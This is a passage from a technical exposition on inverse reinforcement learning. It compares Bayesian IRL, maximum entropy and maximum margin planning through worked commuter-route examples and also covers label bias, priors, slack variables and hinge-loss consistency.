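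A uniform prior suits a learner that starts with no information about the reward, while a Gaussian or Laplacian prior suits problems where most states have rewards near zero. For simulated adventure games, Ramachandran and Amir tried a prior that makes similar states likely to have related rewards, and it gave significantly better results than priors without this information. Ng and Russell's earlier heuristic implicitly uses a Laplacian prior, since Ramachandran and Amir prove that it returns the most probable reward under that prior when the expert is optimal and the learner knows the expert's whole policy.

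The learner must choose one policy even though the posterior covers many rewards. Ramachandran and Amir prove that the policy that is optimal for the posterior mean reward has the least expected loss. This holds because a fixed policy's value is linear in the reward, so its average value over the posterior equals its value under the average reward. For example, suppose there is a 70% posterior probability that the commuter cares only about time, with weights (1, 0), and a 30% probability that she cares only about turns, with weights (0, 1). The mean weights are (0.7, 0.3). With the roadworks described earlier, route A takes one minute longer than B but has one turn fewer, so A's score minus B's is −0.7 + 0.3 = −0.4, and B is the better choice. Choosing B has an expected loss of 0.3, compared with 0.7 for A.

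The posterior has no simple formula in most MDPs, so Ramachandran and Amir draw samples from it and average them. Their algorithm, PolicyWalk, is a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a family of methods that explore a distribution by taking random steps. It works on a grid of possible reward vectors:

1. Pick a starting reward at random and compute its optimal policy.
2. Choose a neighbouring reward on the grid at random.
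3. Check whether the current policy is still optimal for the new reward. If not, update the policy, which usually takes only a few steps because the two rewards are so similar.
4. Move to the new reward if it has a higher posterior probability. If it has a lower one, move with a probability equal to the ratio of the two.

Over many steps, the algorithm visits each reward in proportion to its posterior probability.

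Ramachandran and Amir tested Bayesian IRL on random MDPs with between 10 and 1,000 states. They simulated two imperfect agents. One learned by trial and error but stopped before reaching the optimal policy, and the other planned slightly fewer steps ahead than the task required. Bayesian IRL recovered rewards closer to the true ones than Ng and Russell's algorithm did, and its policies lost less value. Ramachandran and Amir call both improvements substantial. Neither agent's errors followed the Boltzmann formula, so the results suggest that the method can tolerate some mismatch between the assumed and actual errors. However, both agents were close to optimal, and the comparison did not include maximum margin planning.

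The main drawback of standard Bayesian IRL is the amount of computation it needs, because it must solve a planning problem at every sampling step, possibly thousands of times. Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reverse the calculation with ValueWalk, which samples the Q-values first and then computes the rewards that would produce them. This takes much less computation. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used both PolicyWalk and ValueWalk to decide which demonstrations to request next. It also tested a faster variational method, which fits a simpler distribution to the posterior, but found that method's uncertainty estimates unreliable for this purpose. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a variational method that tracks uncertainty in the Q-values,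 because MCMC still scales poorly to problems with many dimensions.

### Three equally good paths

The two methods also model the demonstrator's errors differently. Maximum entropy IRL compares whole paths, while Ramachandran and Amir's likelihood compares the actions available in each state. Ziebart and colleagues show the consequence with three equally good paths from A to B. Path 3 splits from the others at the first junction, while paths 1 and 2 share a road until a second junction.

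Under the path model, each path has a probability of one third. The backward pass gets this result by counting two continuations along the shared road and one along path 3, so the driver takes the shared road two-thirds of the time. Under the action model, the two choices at the first junction have the same Q*, because Q* depends only on the best continuation, not on how many there are. Each choice therefore has a probability of one half, so path 3 has a probability of one half and paths 1 and 2 have one quarter each.

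| | Path 1 | Path 2 | Path 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path model | 33⅓% | 33⅓% | 33⅓% |
| Action model | 25% | 25% | 50% |

This effect is called label bias. It favours paths with fewer branches and can make a worse path the most likely one. If path 3 is worse than the others by 0.5 and β = 1, the action model gives it a probability of about 38% and each of the better paths about 31%. The path model gives path 3 about 23% and each of the others about 38%.

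Label bias also affects the learned reward. If a driver has no preference among the three paths and uses them equally often, a learner with the action model will still infer that path 3 is worse by ln 2, or about 0.69, while a learner with the path model will infer no difference. But the action model can be more realistic. If paths 1 and 2 differ only in which side of a small square they pass, the driver may well think of them as one route and take path 3 half the time. Ziebart and colleagues' path model predicted drivers' routes better than the action model on held-out taxi trips.

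Label bias comes from the action likelihood, so a Bayesian learner could avoid it by combining a prior over rewards with the path model. The causal entropy model also assigns probabilities to individual actions, but its soft values take every continuation into account. In the three-path example, this adds ln 2 to the value of the shared road, so each path again has probability one third.

### Seven trips out of ten

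With only two routes and one decision, the path and action models agree. Suppose the commuter takes route A on 7 of 10 trips. With β = 1, the probability of choosing A depends only on the score gap d = w₁ + w₂:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d))

The log-likelihood of her ten trips is 7 log P(A) + 3 log(1 − P(A)), and its derivative with respect to d is 7 − 10P(A). The best fit therefore has P(A) = 0.7, which gives

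d = ln(7/3) ≈ 0.85.

Maximum entropy IRL reaches the same answer by matching feature counts. Her trips average 20.3 minutes and 5.3 turns, and the model matches these averages only when it gives A a probability of 0.7. Gradient steps from weights of (0, 0) lead to about (0.42, 0.42). Gradient steps from (1, 0) lead to about (0.92, −0.08), which has the same sum and fits equally well.

A Bayesian learner with a flat prior on d also finds that 0.85 is the most probable value, but it obtains a measure of uncertainty as well. For n trips of which a share p use route A, the standard deviation of the posterior is approximately

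1 / √(n × p × (1 − p)).

For 7 of 10 trips, the spread is about 0.69 (the exact figure is about 0.74, because the posterior is slightly lopsided). For 70 of 100 trips, the estimate of d is still 0.85, but the spread falls to about 0.22. The estimate depends on how mixed her choices are, while the spread shrinks as the learner gets more data. The posterior probability that she prefers A (d > 0) is about 91% after ten trips and more than 99.9% after a hundred.

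If she had taken A on all ten trips, the likelihood would keep rising as d increased, so there would be no finite best estimate. A flat prior would not help, because it treats arbitrarily large values of d as being as plausible as small ones. The learner would need a penalty on large weights or a prior that favours moderate ones, such as a Gaussian.

The estimate of 0.85 also assumes β = 1. The trips determine only the product β × d, so with β = 2 the estimated gap would be about 0.42. The same trips could come from a commuter who cares a lot about the difference but chooses carelessly, or from one who cares little but chooses carefully.

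## Does a margin choose one reward arbitrarily?

The weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) both explain why the commuter takes route A, yet maximum margin planning returned neither of them and chose (1, 1). Critics of margin methods regard such a choice as arbitrary. Their argument has three premises:

1. Many rewards make the demonstration optimal.
2. A margin method returns only one of them.
3. The norm ‖w‖ and the disagreement loss L(y) determine which one. The designer picks both, and the demonstration only rules out the rewards that do not fit.

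If all three premises are true, part of what the learned weights express comes from the designer, not the demonstrator. Arora, Doshi and Banerjee (2018), in *A Framework and Method for Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write that Abbeel and Ng's max-margin approach "introduces a bias into the learned reward function", and present maximum entropy as the remedy. The first two premises are not in dispute. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, describes the same situation in classification, where maximizing the margin selects one of infinitely many classifiers that make no training errors. The third premise needs closer examination.

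### Changing the units

If the required margin over route B is lowered from 2 to 1, the program returns (0.5, 0.5) for a single demonstration of route A, so a minute and a turn still have equal weight.

Now suppose the commuter drives exactly as before, but an engineer records turns in tenths of a turn. The difference in counts becomes (1, 10), and the smallest weights with w₁ + 10w₂ ≥ 1 are about (0.0099, 0.099). A whole turn is ten tenths, so in the old units the weights are about (0.01, 0.99), and one turn is now worth a hundred minutes.

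This choice changes what the learner predicts on a new map. With the roadworks described earlier, route A is one minute slower than B but has one turn fewer. The routes tie under (0.5, 0.5), while A is better by 0.98 under (0.01, 0.99). If the engineer had instead recorded time in units of six seconds, the weights would have been about (0.99, 0.01), and the learner would have preferred B. The choice matters even if the goal is only to mimic behaviour, as it was for Ratliff and colleagues, because they wanted to do so on unfamiliar terrain.

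Other ways of measuring the size of w give different weights. If route B were two minutes longer and had one more turn, the difference would be (2, 1). The smallest weights by Euclidean length would be (0.4, 0.2), but the smallest by the sum of absolute values would be (0.5, 0), which ignores turns.

The disagreement loss can also change the relative weights. Suppose A is one minute faster than route B, with the same number of turns, and has one fewer turn than route C, with the same travel time. If B leaves A's road for two segments and C for six, the margin requirements are w₁ ≥ 2 and w₂ ≥ 6, so the program returns (2, 6). A turn then counts as much as three minutes because C leaves A's road for three times as many segments as B does.

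However, the third premise understates the role of the data, because the learned weights depend less on the norm when demonstrations are varied. If the commuter also takes A during the roadworks, and the required margin is again 1, the program must satisfy w₂ − w₁ ≥ 1 as well as w₁ + w₂ ≥ 1. The smallest weights that satisfy both are (0, 1), whether the engineer counts turns or tenths of turns. The true weights could still be (0.2, 0.9), but they can no longer favour time over turns.

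An engineer can also rescale every feature to have the same spread across the training data. The units then have no effect, but the weights depend on which routes are in the data.

### The norm as a prior

A defender of margins can reply that the norm is a reasonable belief about rewards, and that every learner needs some such belief. Choi and Kim (2011), in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give this reply a precise form. They look for the maximum a posteriori (MAP) reward, which is the single reward with the highest posterior probability, and they allow likelihoods of the form

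P(demonstrations | w) ∝ exp(ζ × fit(w)).

The fit is any measure of how well the weights agree with the demonstrations, and ζ sets how much it counts. To represent maximum margin planning without its disagreement loss, they use V_E(w) − V*(w), the demonstrator's reward minus the best achievable reward. With the linear penalty on slack (q = 1) and a Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance σ² on each weight, the logarithm of the posterior is, up to a constant,

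−ζ[V*(w) − V_E(w)] − ‖w‖² / (2σ²).

Maximising this is the same as minimising

V*(w) − V_E(w) + (λ/2)‖w‖², where λ = 1/(ζσ²),

and this is the objective of maximum margin planning with L(y) set to zero. Choi and Kim (2015), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, print the proof, though their likelihood for the squared penalty lacks a minus sign that it needs. The 2011 theorem covers other methods too. Ng and Russell's method for sampled trajectories uses the same fit with a uniform prior, and maximum entropy IRL uses its own log-likelihood with a uniform prior.

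The theorem explains the effect of the units. A Gaussian prior with equal variances assumes that one unit of each feature typically matters about equally. If turns are recorded in tenths, the prior assumes that a tenth of a turn typically matters about as much as a minute, so a whole turn matters about ten times as much. Keeping whatever units the sensors produce therefore sets a prior unintentionally. An engineer who has evidence about how people value turns can instead choose units to match it, and the choice is then no longer arbitrary.

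Two problems weaken the theorem as a defence of the full method. First, without the disagreement loss L(y), the objective has a trivial solution. If the learner knows the demonstrator's value exactly, the first term cannot fall below zero, and both terms equal zero at w = 0, so the most probable reward is the zero reward, which explains nothing. Sampling error in the estimate of V_E can move the solution away from zero. Second, restoring L(y) prevents this and the same algebra still works, but L(y) then belongs to the likelihood, so the prior cannot justify the 2 and the 6 in the example with three routes.

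Choi and Kim's likelihood for the margin method is the Boltzmann model without its normalising constant. For a choice between two routes with score gap d > 0 and ζ = 1, the formula assigns 1 to route A and exp(−d) to route B. These numbers add up to more than 1, and their total depends on the weights. Dividing each by the total gives A a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−d)), the same as in the maximum entropy model.

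### What maximum entropy leaves open

Arora and colleagues prefer the maximum entropy distribution because it is "maximally noncommittal to any one trajectory". This argument is about trajectories and does not determine which reward the driver has. The maximum entropy method still returns a single weight vector, as maximum margin planning does.

For the single demonstration of route A, a common version of the method picks the same direction as the margin. It minimises

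log(1 + exp(−d)) + (λ/2)‖w‖²,

and at the minimum w is a multiple of the difference in counts, (1, 1). With λ = 0.5, the weights are about (0.52, 0.52). Recording turns in tenths again makes one turn worth a hundred minutes. Anyone who objects to the margin's choice must also object to this one.

The two methods can disagree when there are more comparisons. Suppose the commuter makes two trips. Her route saves a minute over the alternative on one trip and two turns on the other, so the differences are (1, 0) and (0, 2). With a margin of 1 on each trip, the smallest weights are (1, 0.5), which make a minute worth two turns. The penalised likelihood gives weights of about (0.40, 0.52) with λ = 1, so a turn appears to matter more than a minute. With λ = 0.01 it gives about (3.36, 2.24), and a minute appears to matter more.

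As the penalty shrinks further, the ratio in this example approaches the margin's 2 to 1. Rosset, Zhu and Hastie (2004), in *Margin Maximizing Loss Functions*, prove that this happens in general if the data are separable, which here means that some reward places every demonstration strictly above its alternatives. Their theorem covers the logistic loss, the exponential loss, the hinge and the squared hinge. The reason is easiest to see from the maximum entropy loss for one demonstration:

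−log P(demonstration) = log(1 + Σ exp(−gap(y))),

where the sum runs over the alternatives y. With a weak penalty, the weights grow and all the gaps grow with them. The exponential of the smallest gap then dwarfs the others, so the best direction is the one that makes the smallest gap as large as possible for a given size of w. Rosset and colleagues state their result for many classes in terms of a separate weight vector for each class, whereas all paths share one vector, but the argument is the same when the number of paths is finite. The limit corresponds to a margin method that demands the same margin over every alternative. The likelihood has no counterpart to the disagreement loss.

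The choice of norm also matters in the limit. Rosset and colleagues show that penalizing the sum of the weights' absolute values leads to the largest margin under that norm. Ziebart and colleagues' fitting algorithm has an effect similar to this penalty. When the difference in counts is (1, 1), the weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and every point on the line segment between them have the same margin under this norm.

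Removing the penalty does not remove the preference either. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, analyse ordinary gradient descent on the logistic loss without any penalty. They prove that on separable data, where the weights grow without limit, their values after t steps are

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t),

where ŵ is the smallest vector that gives every comparison a gap of at least 1, and the remainder ρ(t) grows so slowly that it stops affecting the direction. The learner ends up pointing in the max-margin direction although nobody asked it for a margin.

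This convergence is extremely slow. In the two-trip example, gradient descent starting from zero with a step size of 1 reaches a ratio w₁/w₂ of about 1.66 after a thousand steps and 1.82 after a million, while the limit is 2. The result is also specific to gradient descent. Soudry and colleagues note that adaptive training algorithms such as Adam lead to other solutions.

Two learners can still make different predictions when their weights converge to the same direction. If the commuter always takes A over B, every gradient step adds the same amount to both weights. If a learner starts at (1, 0), its weight on minutes therefore stays one higher than its weight on turns. During the roadworks, it gives route B a probability of about 73%, while a learner that starts at (0, 0) gives 50%, however long they train.

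These results apply only to separable data, meaning data that some reward can fit perfectly. A commuter who takes B on some mornings does not meet that condition. Rosset and colleagues expect separable data to become less common as samples grow, but consider it normal when there are very many features. They also leave open whether the max-margin solution predicts better than a penalised one.

### Keeping more than one reward

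Of these outputs, only a posterior keeps the alternatives. Suppose the commuter's trips show only that she prefers A to B, and the prior on the two weights is Gaussian with equal variances. The posterior then gives a 50% probability that she still prefers A during the roadworks. A single vector such as (0.5, 0.5) predicts a tie, which might mean that she values the two things equally or that the learner has too little data to tell. The posterior distinguishes these cases because it also shows how widely the weights could vary.

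The units also affect a posterior if the prior depends on them. Recording turns in tenths and using the same prior for the new weights raises the probability that she prefers A during the roadworks from 50% to about 94%, although the trips provide no evidence for the increase.

To act, a learner must also turn its posterior into one policy, and Choi and Kim argue that the usual way of doing this can fail. Their example is a chain of five states with a discount factor of 0.9. One action moves right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4, and the other always returns to the leftmost state. The true rewards are 0.1 at the left end, 1 at the right end and 0 in between, so the best policy is to try to move right in every state. The learner observes the best action in every state, knows the three middle rewards, and must infer the other two, which lie between 0 and 1. The priors are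 Gaussians centred on the true values, with a variance of 1.

The optimal policy for the posterior mean reward chooses the wrong action in the leftmost state, or in the two leftmost states if the prior is uniform. The MAP reward gives the right policy in both cases. Choi and Kim attribute the mean's errors to averaging over rewards that are inconsistent with the behaviour.

The numbers support this explanation. If an agent that cannot move further stays where it is, moving right everywhere is optimal only when the left reward is less than about 0.26 times the right reward, which is true of only 13% of the possible pairs. The priors peak at the true values, but restricting rewards to the range from 0 to 1 moves the prior means to about 0.47 and 0.54. A few observations are not enough to move the average into the narrow region where moving right everywhere is optimal.

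But the example is consistent with Ramachandran and Amir's proof that the posterior mean gives the policy with the least expected loss. The expectation in that proof includes the possibility that the demonstrator made mistakes, and the demonstrator in the chain made none. More demonstrations of the same actions would concentrate the posterior on rewards that favour moving right. The example shows that the posterior mean can be unreliable when there are few demonstrations, and the MAP reward avoids this problem only by discarding the other possible rewards again.

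A second experiment, a simplified car race with 3,150 states, gave a similar result. The expert valued reaching the goal at 1 and high speed at 0.1. Choi and Kim's MAP method learned 1.00 and 0.29, and the posterior mean was 0.96 and 0.32. On average, the expert reached the goal in about 20 steps, the MAP policy in 25 and the posterior mean's policy in 33. For a slower, more careful expert, both estimates produced the expert's policy.

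### The gridworld results

Choi and Kim also compared margin, maximum entropy and Bayesian methods on simulated grids, where they knew the true reward weights. The agent could move in four directions, but 30% of its moves failed and sent it in a random direction. Each grid was divided into square regions, each with its own reward weight. Each method was given ten 50-step trajectories from an optimal expert, and Choi and Kim averaged the results over ten such data sets.

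They used two measures. The weight error is the Euclidean distance between the learned and true weights. The policy loss is the value that the learned policy loses under the true weights, the measure that Arora and Doshi prefer. On the 24 × 24 grid with 36 weights, the results were:

| Method | Prior | Weight error | Policy loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum margin planning | Gaussian | 0.85 | 10.74 |
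| Maximum entropy | Uniform | 6.05 | 0.33 |
| Maximum entropy likelihood, MAP | Gaussian | 0.83 | 0.19 |
| Bayesian IRL, posterior mean | Uniform | 3.27 | 1.38 |
| Bayesian IRL, posterior mean | Gaussian | 0.86 | 2.21 |
| Bayesian IRL, MAP | Uniform | 4.45 | 0.13 |
| Bayesian IRL, MAP | Gaussian | 0.83 | 0.16 |

Maximum margin planning has one of the lowest weight errors and by far the highest policy loss. Its loss is between 8.87 and 16.32 on all six combinations of grid and region size. Maximum entropy has the highest weight error but a low policy loss.

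The weight error is a poor guide here. Choi and Kim state that they drew the true weights from a Gaussian with mean zero and variance 0.1, in which case a learner that returned zero for all 36 weights would have an error of about 1.9. But if 0.1 was in fact the standard deviation, the all-zero answer would score 0.6, and for the other five problems it would come very close to the margin method's results:

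| Number of weights | Margin method's error | All-zero weights, if 0.1 is the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 36 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| 64 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| 144 | 1.26 | 1.20 |
| 256 | 1.61 | 1.60 |
| 576 | 2.38 | 2.40 |
| 1,024 | 3.17 | 3.20 |

It seems more likely that 0.1 was the standard deviation than the variance. The expert cannot have visited even half of the 1,024 regions in 500 recorded steps. If the variance was 0.1, all-zero weights would have an error of about 10, and an error of 3.17 would require accurate estimates for hundreds of regions that the learner never saw the expert enter. If 0.1 was the standard deviation, the margin method's weights were no closer to the truth than all-zero weights would have been.

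Maximum entropy's high weight error may be largely due to scale. The expert behaved optimally, so an unpenalised likelihood tends to favour large weights, which can be far from the true ones and still give the same policy. Choi and Kim themselves warn in their 2015 paper that the distance between rewards "can yield meaningless results", and they report only policy loss and prediction errors.

The margin method clearly had the highest policy loss, but its norm does not explain why. The MAP method with the maximum entropy likelihood had the same kind of Gaussian prior, and its policy loss was 0.19. Choi and Kim also gave all the methods with this prior the distribution from which they had drawn the true weights, an advantage the methods would not have in real applications.

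Choi and Kim attribute the margin method's poor policies to the small amount of training data, as Boularias and Chaib-draa had done in an earlier study. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Choi and Kim used about 23 times as much data in 2015 (240 trajectories of 48 steps) on a grid of the same size. They left out the results for maximum margin planning because it still did significantly worse than the other methods. The missing disagreement loss is another possible cause. If they ran the version their theorem describes, it would tend towards zero weights, and almost any policy is optimal when the weights are close to zero.

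Their claim that the MAP estimate was consistently better than the posterior mean holds for the Gaussian prior on all four problems where they report both estimates. It doesn't hold for the uniform prior, with which the MAP estimate had a higher weight error on all four problems and a higher policy loss on one.

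## Can slack variables express how suboptimal a demonstration is?

The expert in Choi and Kim's grids never made a mistake, but human demonstrators do, and the second standard objection to margins is that they cannot represent degrees of error. Ziebart and colleagues raised it in 2008, writing that maximum margin planning has significant drawbacks when no single reward makes the demonstrated behaviour both optimal and significantly better than every alternative. They thought this happens often, either because the demonstrator is imperfect or because the planner covers only part of the relevant state space. They do not list the drawbacks, so testing the objection requires working out what the max-margin program returns in such cases.

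Without slack variables, the program may have no solution when demonstrations conflict. If the commuter takes route A on some mornings and route B on others, and the required margin is 1, the score gap d would have to be both at least 1 and at most −1. With slack variables, the program always has a solution, because any weights satisfy the constraints if the slack is large enough. The penalty on ‖w‖² makes the best weights unique.

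A more serious possibility is that the answer does not depend on how often she takes the worse route.

### Two routes

Let p be the share of trips on route A, with p above one half. Each trip is a separate demonstration, and the required margin is 1 whichever route she takes. A trip on A then has a hinge loss of max(0, 1 − d), and a trip on B has a hinge loss of max(0, 1 + d). If there is no penalty on the weights, the average loss for d between −1 and 1 is

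p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 + d) = 1 − (2p − 1)d.

The average loss falls as d increases to 1. Beyond that, the trips on A add no loss, and the average becomes (1 − p)(1 + d), which rises with d. The minimum is therefore at d = 1, whether p is 0.51 or 0.99. *On the Consistency of Max-Margin Losses* (Nowak-Vila, Rudi and Bach, 2021) gives the same result for the support vector machine, where the best score is exactly 1 for every probability strictly between one half and one.

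This loss of information doesn't affect a planner that only has to choose between these two routes, because it still correctly ranks A first, but it matters on a new map. Suppose that on half of her trips route A saves a minute, and she takes it 55% of the time. On the other half it saves a turn, and she takes it 95% of the time. The plain hinge (q = 1) gives weights of (1, 1), as if she valued a minute and a turn equally, while the likelihood gives about (0.20, 2.94). If roadworks then make A a minute slower than B but leave it with one turn fewer, the plain hinge predicts a tie, while the likelihood strongly favours A. The strength of her preference is therefore useful even when the learner only has to imitate her.

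A penalty on the weights restores some of this information. Adding (λ/2)d² to the average loss gives

d = min(1, (2p − 1)/λ).

For p = 0.7, the gap d is 0.4 with λ = 1 and 0.8 with λ = 0.5. With λ = 0.1 it is 1, as it is for every p of at least 0.55. Anyone who knows λ can calculate p from d as long as d is below 1. But the designer chooses λ, and in the usual theory for large samples λ shrinks towards zero. In that limit, d is 1 for every p above one half.

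Variety in the demonstrations also helps. Suppose route A saves one minute on half of the trips and three minutes on the other half. Let w be the value of a minute. A careless driver takes A on 60% of the trips where it saves one minute and 77% of those where it saves three, while a more careful driver takes it on 73% and 95%. The plain hinge gives w = 1/3 for the careless driver and w = 1 for the careful one. The result is still coarse because w can only take these two values here, so an even more careful driver would also get w = 1.

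### Squaring the shortfall

With q = 2, the average loss for d between −1 and 1 is

p(1 − d)² + (1 − p)(1 + d)².

Its derivative is 2[d − (2p − 1)], so the minimum is at

d = 2p − 1.

With the squared hinge, the gap d rises steadily with p, from 0.02 at p = 0.51 to 0.98 at p = 0.99, so the learner can recover the share as p = (1 + d)/2. For 7 trips out of 10, the gap is 0.4, compared with 0.85 for the likelihood. A penalty of (λ/2)d² divides the gap by 1 + λ/2, which is easy to undo. In the example with minutes and turns, the squared hinge gives weights of (0.1, 0.9) and predicts route A during the roadworks.

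With two routes, the objection holds for the plain hinge but not for the squared hinge, which Ratliff and colleagues used in their experiments.

Recovering p also requires knowing the margins, which need not be equal. Suppose the disagreement loss counts road segments, and B uses six that A avoids while A uses two that B avoids. The required margin is then 6 when the commuter demonstrates A and 2 when she demonstrates B. The squared hinge then gives

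d = 6p − 2(1 − p) = 8p − 2,

which is positive whenever p is above 0.25. If she takes A on only 40% of mornings, the learner still scores A higher, by 1.2. This is the right choice for keeping disagreement low. A robot that always takes A departs from her path by 1.2 segments on average, while one that always takes B departs from it by 2.4. But it is a poor guide to which route she prefers. The plain hinge gives d = −2 for the same data, so it puts her usual route first and accepts twice the disagreement.

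### Three routes

The squared hinge does less well when the commuter has more than two options. Suppose she takes three routes on 40%, 30% and 30% of her trips. Each route can have its own score, and every disagreement has a loss of 1.

Start with all three scores equal. Every trip then misses its margin by 1, so the average loss is 1 for both hinges. Now give the first route a lead of g over the other two, with g between 0 and 1. Trips on the first route miss their margin by 1 − g, and all other trips miss it by 1 + g:

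plain hinge: 0.4(1 − g) + 0.6(1 + g) = 1 + 0.2g

squared hinge: 0.4(1 − g)² + 0.6(1 + g)² = 1 + 0.4g + g²

Both averages increase with g, so giving the most popular route a lead makes the fit worse. Giving one of the less popular routes the highest score is worse still, and separating the two lower routes increases the shortfalls. The plain hinge therefore has its minimum where all three scores are equal. So does the squared hinge, because an average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average.

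The likelihood has no such difficulty. With a free score for each route, the best fit reproduces the observed shares exactly, and the difference between two scores is the logarithm of the ratio of their shares. The first route leads each of the others by

ln(0.4/0.3) = ln(4/3) ≈ 0.29.

The tie disappears when one route accounts for more than half of the trips. With shares of 60%, 30% and 10%, the plain hinge gives the first route a lead of 1, and the squared hinge gives it a lead of 0.2, which is again 2p − 1. But both still leave the second and third routes tied, although she takes the second three times as often as the third. The likelihood puts the first route ahead of the second by ln 2, or about 0.69, and the second ahead of the third by ln 3, or about 1.10.

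These results depend on treating each trip as a separate example. Ratliff and colleagues also allow an example to be an entire policy, so an engineer could merge the trips into one demonstration that takes each route with its observed frequency. Let vₖ be the score of route k and pₖ its share, and set the disagreement loss of route k to 1 − pₖ, the share of trips that did not use it. The shortfall is then

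max over k of [vₖ + 1 − pₖ] − (p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + p₃v₃).

A maximum is at least as large as any weighted average of the same numbers, so the shortfall is at least 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + p₃²). The shortfall equals this bound only when vₖ + 1 − pₖ is the same for every route, that is, when the scores differ by exactly as much as the shares do. The 40% route now leads by 0.1 with either hinge, and with only two routes even the plain hinge gives d = 2p − 1. However, this remedy needs many trips with the same start, goal and map, so it does not help when each map comes with a single demonstration.

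### When a max-margin loss is consistent

The three-way tie is an example of inconsistency, a known problem in classification. A training loss is consistent if minimising it on unlimited data leads to the best possible decision. When all disagreements are penalised equally, the best decision is to choose the most common route. In the example, this is wrong on 60% of trips, but any other choice is wrong on 70%. Minimising either hinge loss leaves the three routes tied, so it cannot identify the best one, even with unlimited data.

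Liu (2007), in *Fisher Consistency of Multicategory Support Vector Machines*, examined several ways of extending support vector machines beyond two classes. As Nowak-Vila and colleagues summarise it, the version that corresponds to the plain hinge is consistent for equal costs only if some option has a probability of at least one half. This always holds with two options, so the problem does not arise there. Liu also proposed two repairs for the inconsistent versions: bounding the scores, and truncating the hinge so that its loss cannot grow indefinitely. In 2010, Glasmachers published a purported proof that the plain-hinge version is consistent, but added an erratum in January 2011 stating that the claim itself was wrong.

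Equal costs are a special case, since maximum margin planning normally charges more for larger departures. Nowak-Vila and colleagues ask which symmetric disagreement losses make the plain hinge consistent when there are more than two options. They prove that the loss must be a distance, so that a detour through a third path is never shorter than going direct, and that it must pass a further test. For any three paths y₁, y₂ and y₃, there must be a path z, possibly one of the three, that lies between every pair:

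L(y₁, y₂) = L(y₁, z) + L(z, y₂)

L(y₁, y₃) = L(y₁, z) + L(z, y₃)

L(y₂, y₃) = L(y₂, z) + L(z, y₃)

Three separate roads with the same number of segments fail this test unless there is a path halfway between them. Counting unvisited states, as in the simplest version of maximum margin planning, therefore does not guarantee consistency. Nowak-Vila and colleagues leave open whether passing the test is enough for consistency. They prove that the plain hinge is consistent if the loss is a distance along a tree (a network without loops), or if the loss is any distance and one option has a probability of at least one half.

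The simplest tree is a line, such as three parallel tracks across a park, with a disagreement of 1 between neighbours and 2 between the outer tracks. Suppose a walker takes the left track 40% of the time and the other two 30% each. The expected disagreement is then 0.9 for the left track, 0.7 for the middle one and 1.1 for the right one. The plain hinge correctly scores the middle track highest as the best compromise, but it scores both outer tracks 1 lower, so the scores don't show that the walker takes the left track most often. Consistency in this sense is a guarantee about decisions under the designer's disagreement loss, and a learner can be consistent without learning what the demonstrator likes best.

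The same limit applies to the repairs that Nowak-Vila and colleagues study. The ordinary hinge loss compares the demonstration with the best-scoring alternative, which can be a single path or a random mixture of paths. Their restricted version allows only mixtures for which the demonstrated path would have been the best prediction, which makes it consistent when all disagreements are penalized equally. For the commuter's three routes, it gives the 40% route a lead of 1 over the others, but it would give the same lead if the shares were 90%, 5% and 5%. An earlier loss, which nests a minimum inside the maximum, is consistent for every disagreement loss, though it does not reduce to the support vector machine for two classes. It is unclear whether the restricted search can be made fast for problems with very many possible outputs, such as paths on a map.

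### What the 2006 guarantee assumes

Ratliff and colleagues' bound on the total disagreement over n planning problems does not cover mixed behaviour, because it assumes that some weights w* meet every margin with no slack. Before the designer chooses a value of λ, the bound is

(1/λ)(1 + ln n) + nλ‖w*‖².

The designer can choose λ = √(1 + ln n) / (‖w*‖√n), which makes the two terms equal. Their sum is then 2‖w*‖√(n(1 + ln n)), which is twice the bound Ratliff and colleagues give but grows at the same rate.

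If a commuter takes both routes on the same map, no such w* exists, because no reward can put each route ahead of the other. For cases without perfect weights, Ratliff and colleagues say only that the learner can achieve "a competitive ratio that scales inversely with the margin", where a competitive ratio compares the learner's loss with the best achievable. They give neither a formula nor a proof.

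The standard theory behind their theorem gives a weaker bound on the average disagreement, which is at most the average hinge loss of the best fixed weights, plus terms that vanish as n grows. For a commuter who takes A on 70% of trips, the best average hinge loss is 0.6. Always choosing A would disagree with her on only 30% of trips, so the bound is twice what is achievable. For the three routes, the bound is 1, which guarantees nothing because disagreement can't exceed 100% of trips. Nowak-Vila and colleagues note more generally that the hinge loss is an upper bound on the disagreement, but usually a very loose one.

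### What a slack variable measures

Slack variables may express how suboptimal the commuter is when the reward cannot, since each one belongs to a single demonstration. With two routes, a margin of 1 and the plain hinge, the fitted reward for A is 1 higher than for B. Every trip on A has zero slack, and every trip on B has a slack of 2, made up of the 1 in reward she lost by taking B and the margin of 1 that B would have needed over A.

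Slack is therefore related to suboptimality, since it is always at least as large as the reward the demonstration loses under the learned weights. But it is not a probability of error, because the slack on a B trip is 2 whether B trips make up 1% of the data or 49%. We can recover p from the average slack, 2(1 − p), but only because the average depends on the share of B trips, which we could have counted without fitting a reward. Doubling the required margin would also double every slack variable in this example without any change in her driving.

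Even an optimal demonstration can have positive slack. With the squared hinge and p = 0.7, the fitted gap is 0.4, so each trip on A has a slack of 0.6 although A is the better route. A low penalty on slack has a similar effect. In the earlier example with C = 0.25, the only demonstration was the best path under the fitted reward and still had a slack of 1.5.

Slack also exists only for demonstrations in the training data. On a new map, the learner has weights and a planner, but no slack variable from which to predict how likely the commuter is to take the worse route. A designer who already knows that some demonstrations are poor can reduce their influence by lowering their weighting factors βᵢ, but the program does not infer the quality of a demonstration from the data.

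### Between the hinge and the likelihood

The plain hinge and the maximum entropy loss are two settings of one formula:

(1/β) log Σ exp(β[w · f(y) + κL(y)]) − w · f(demonstration)

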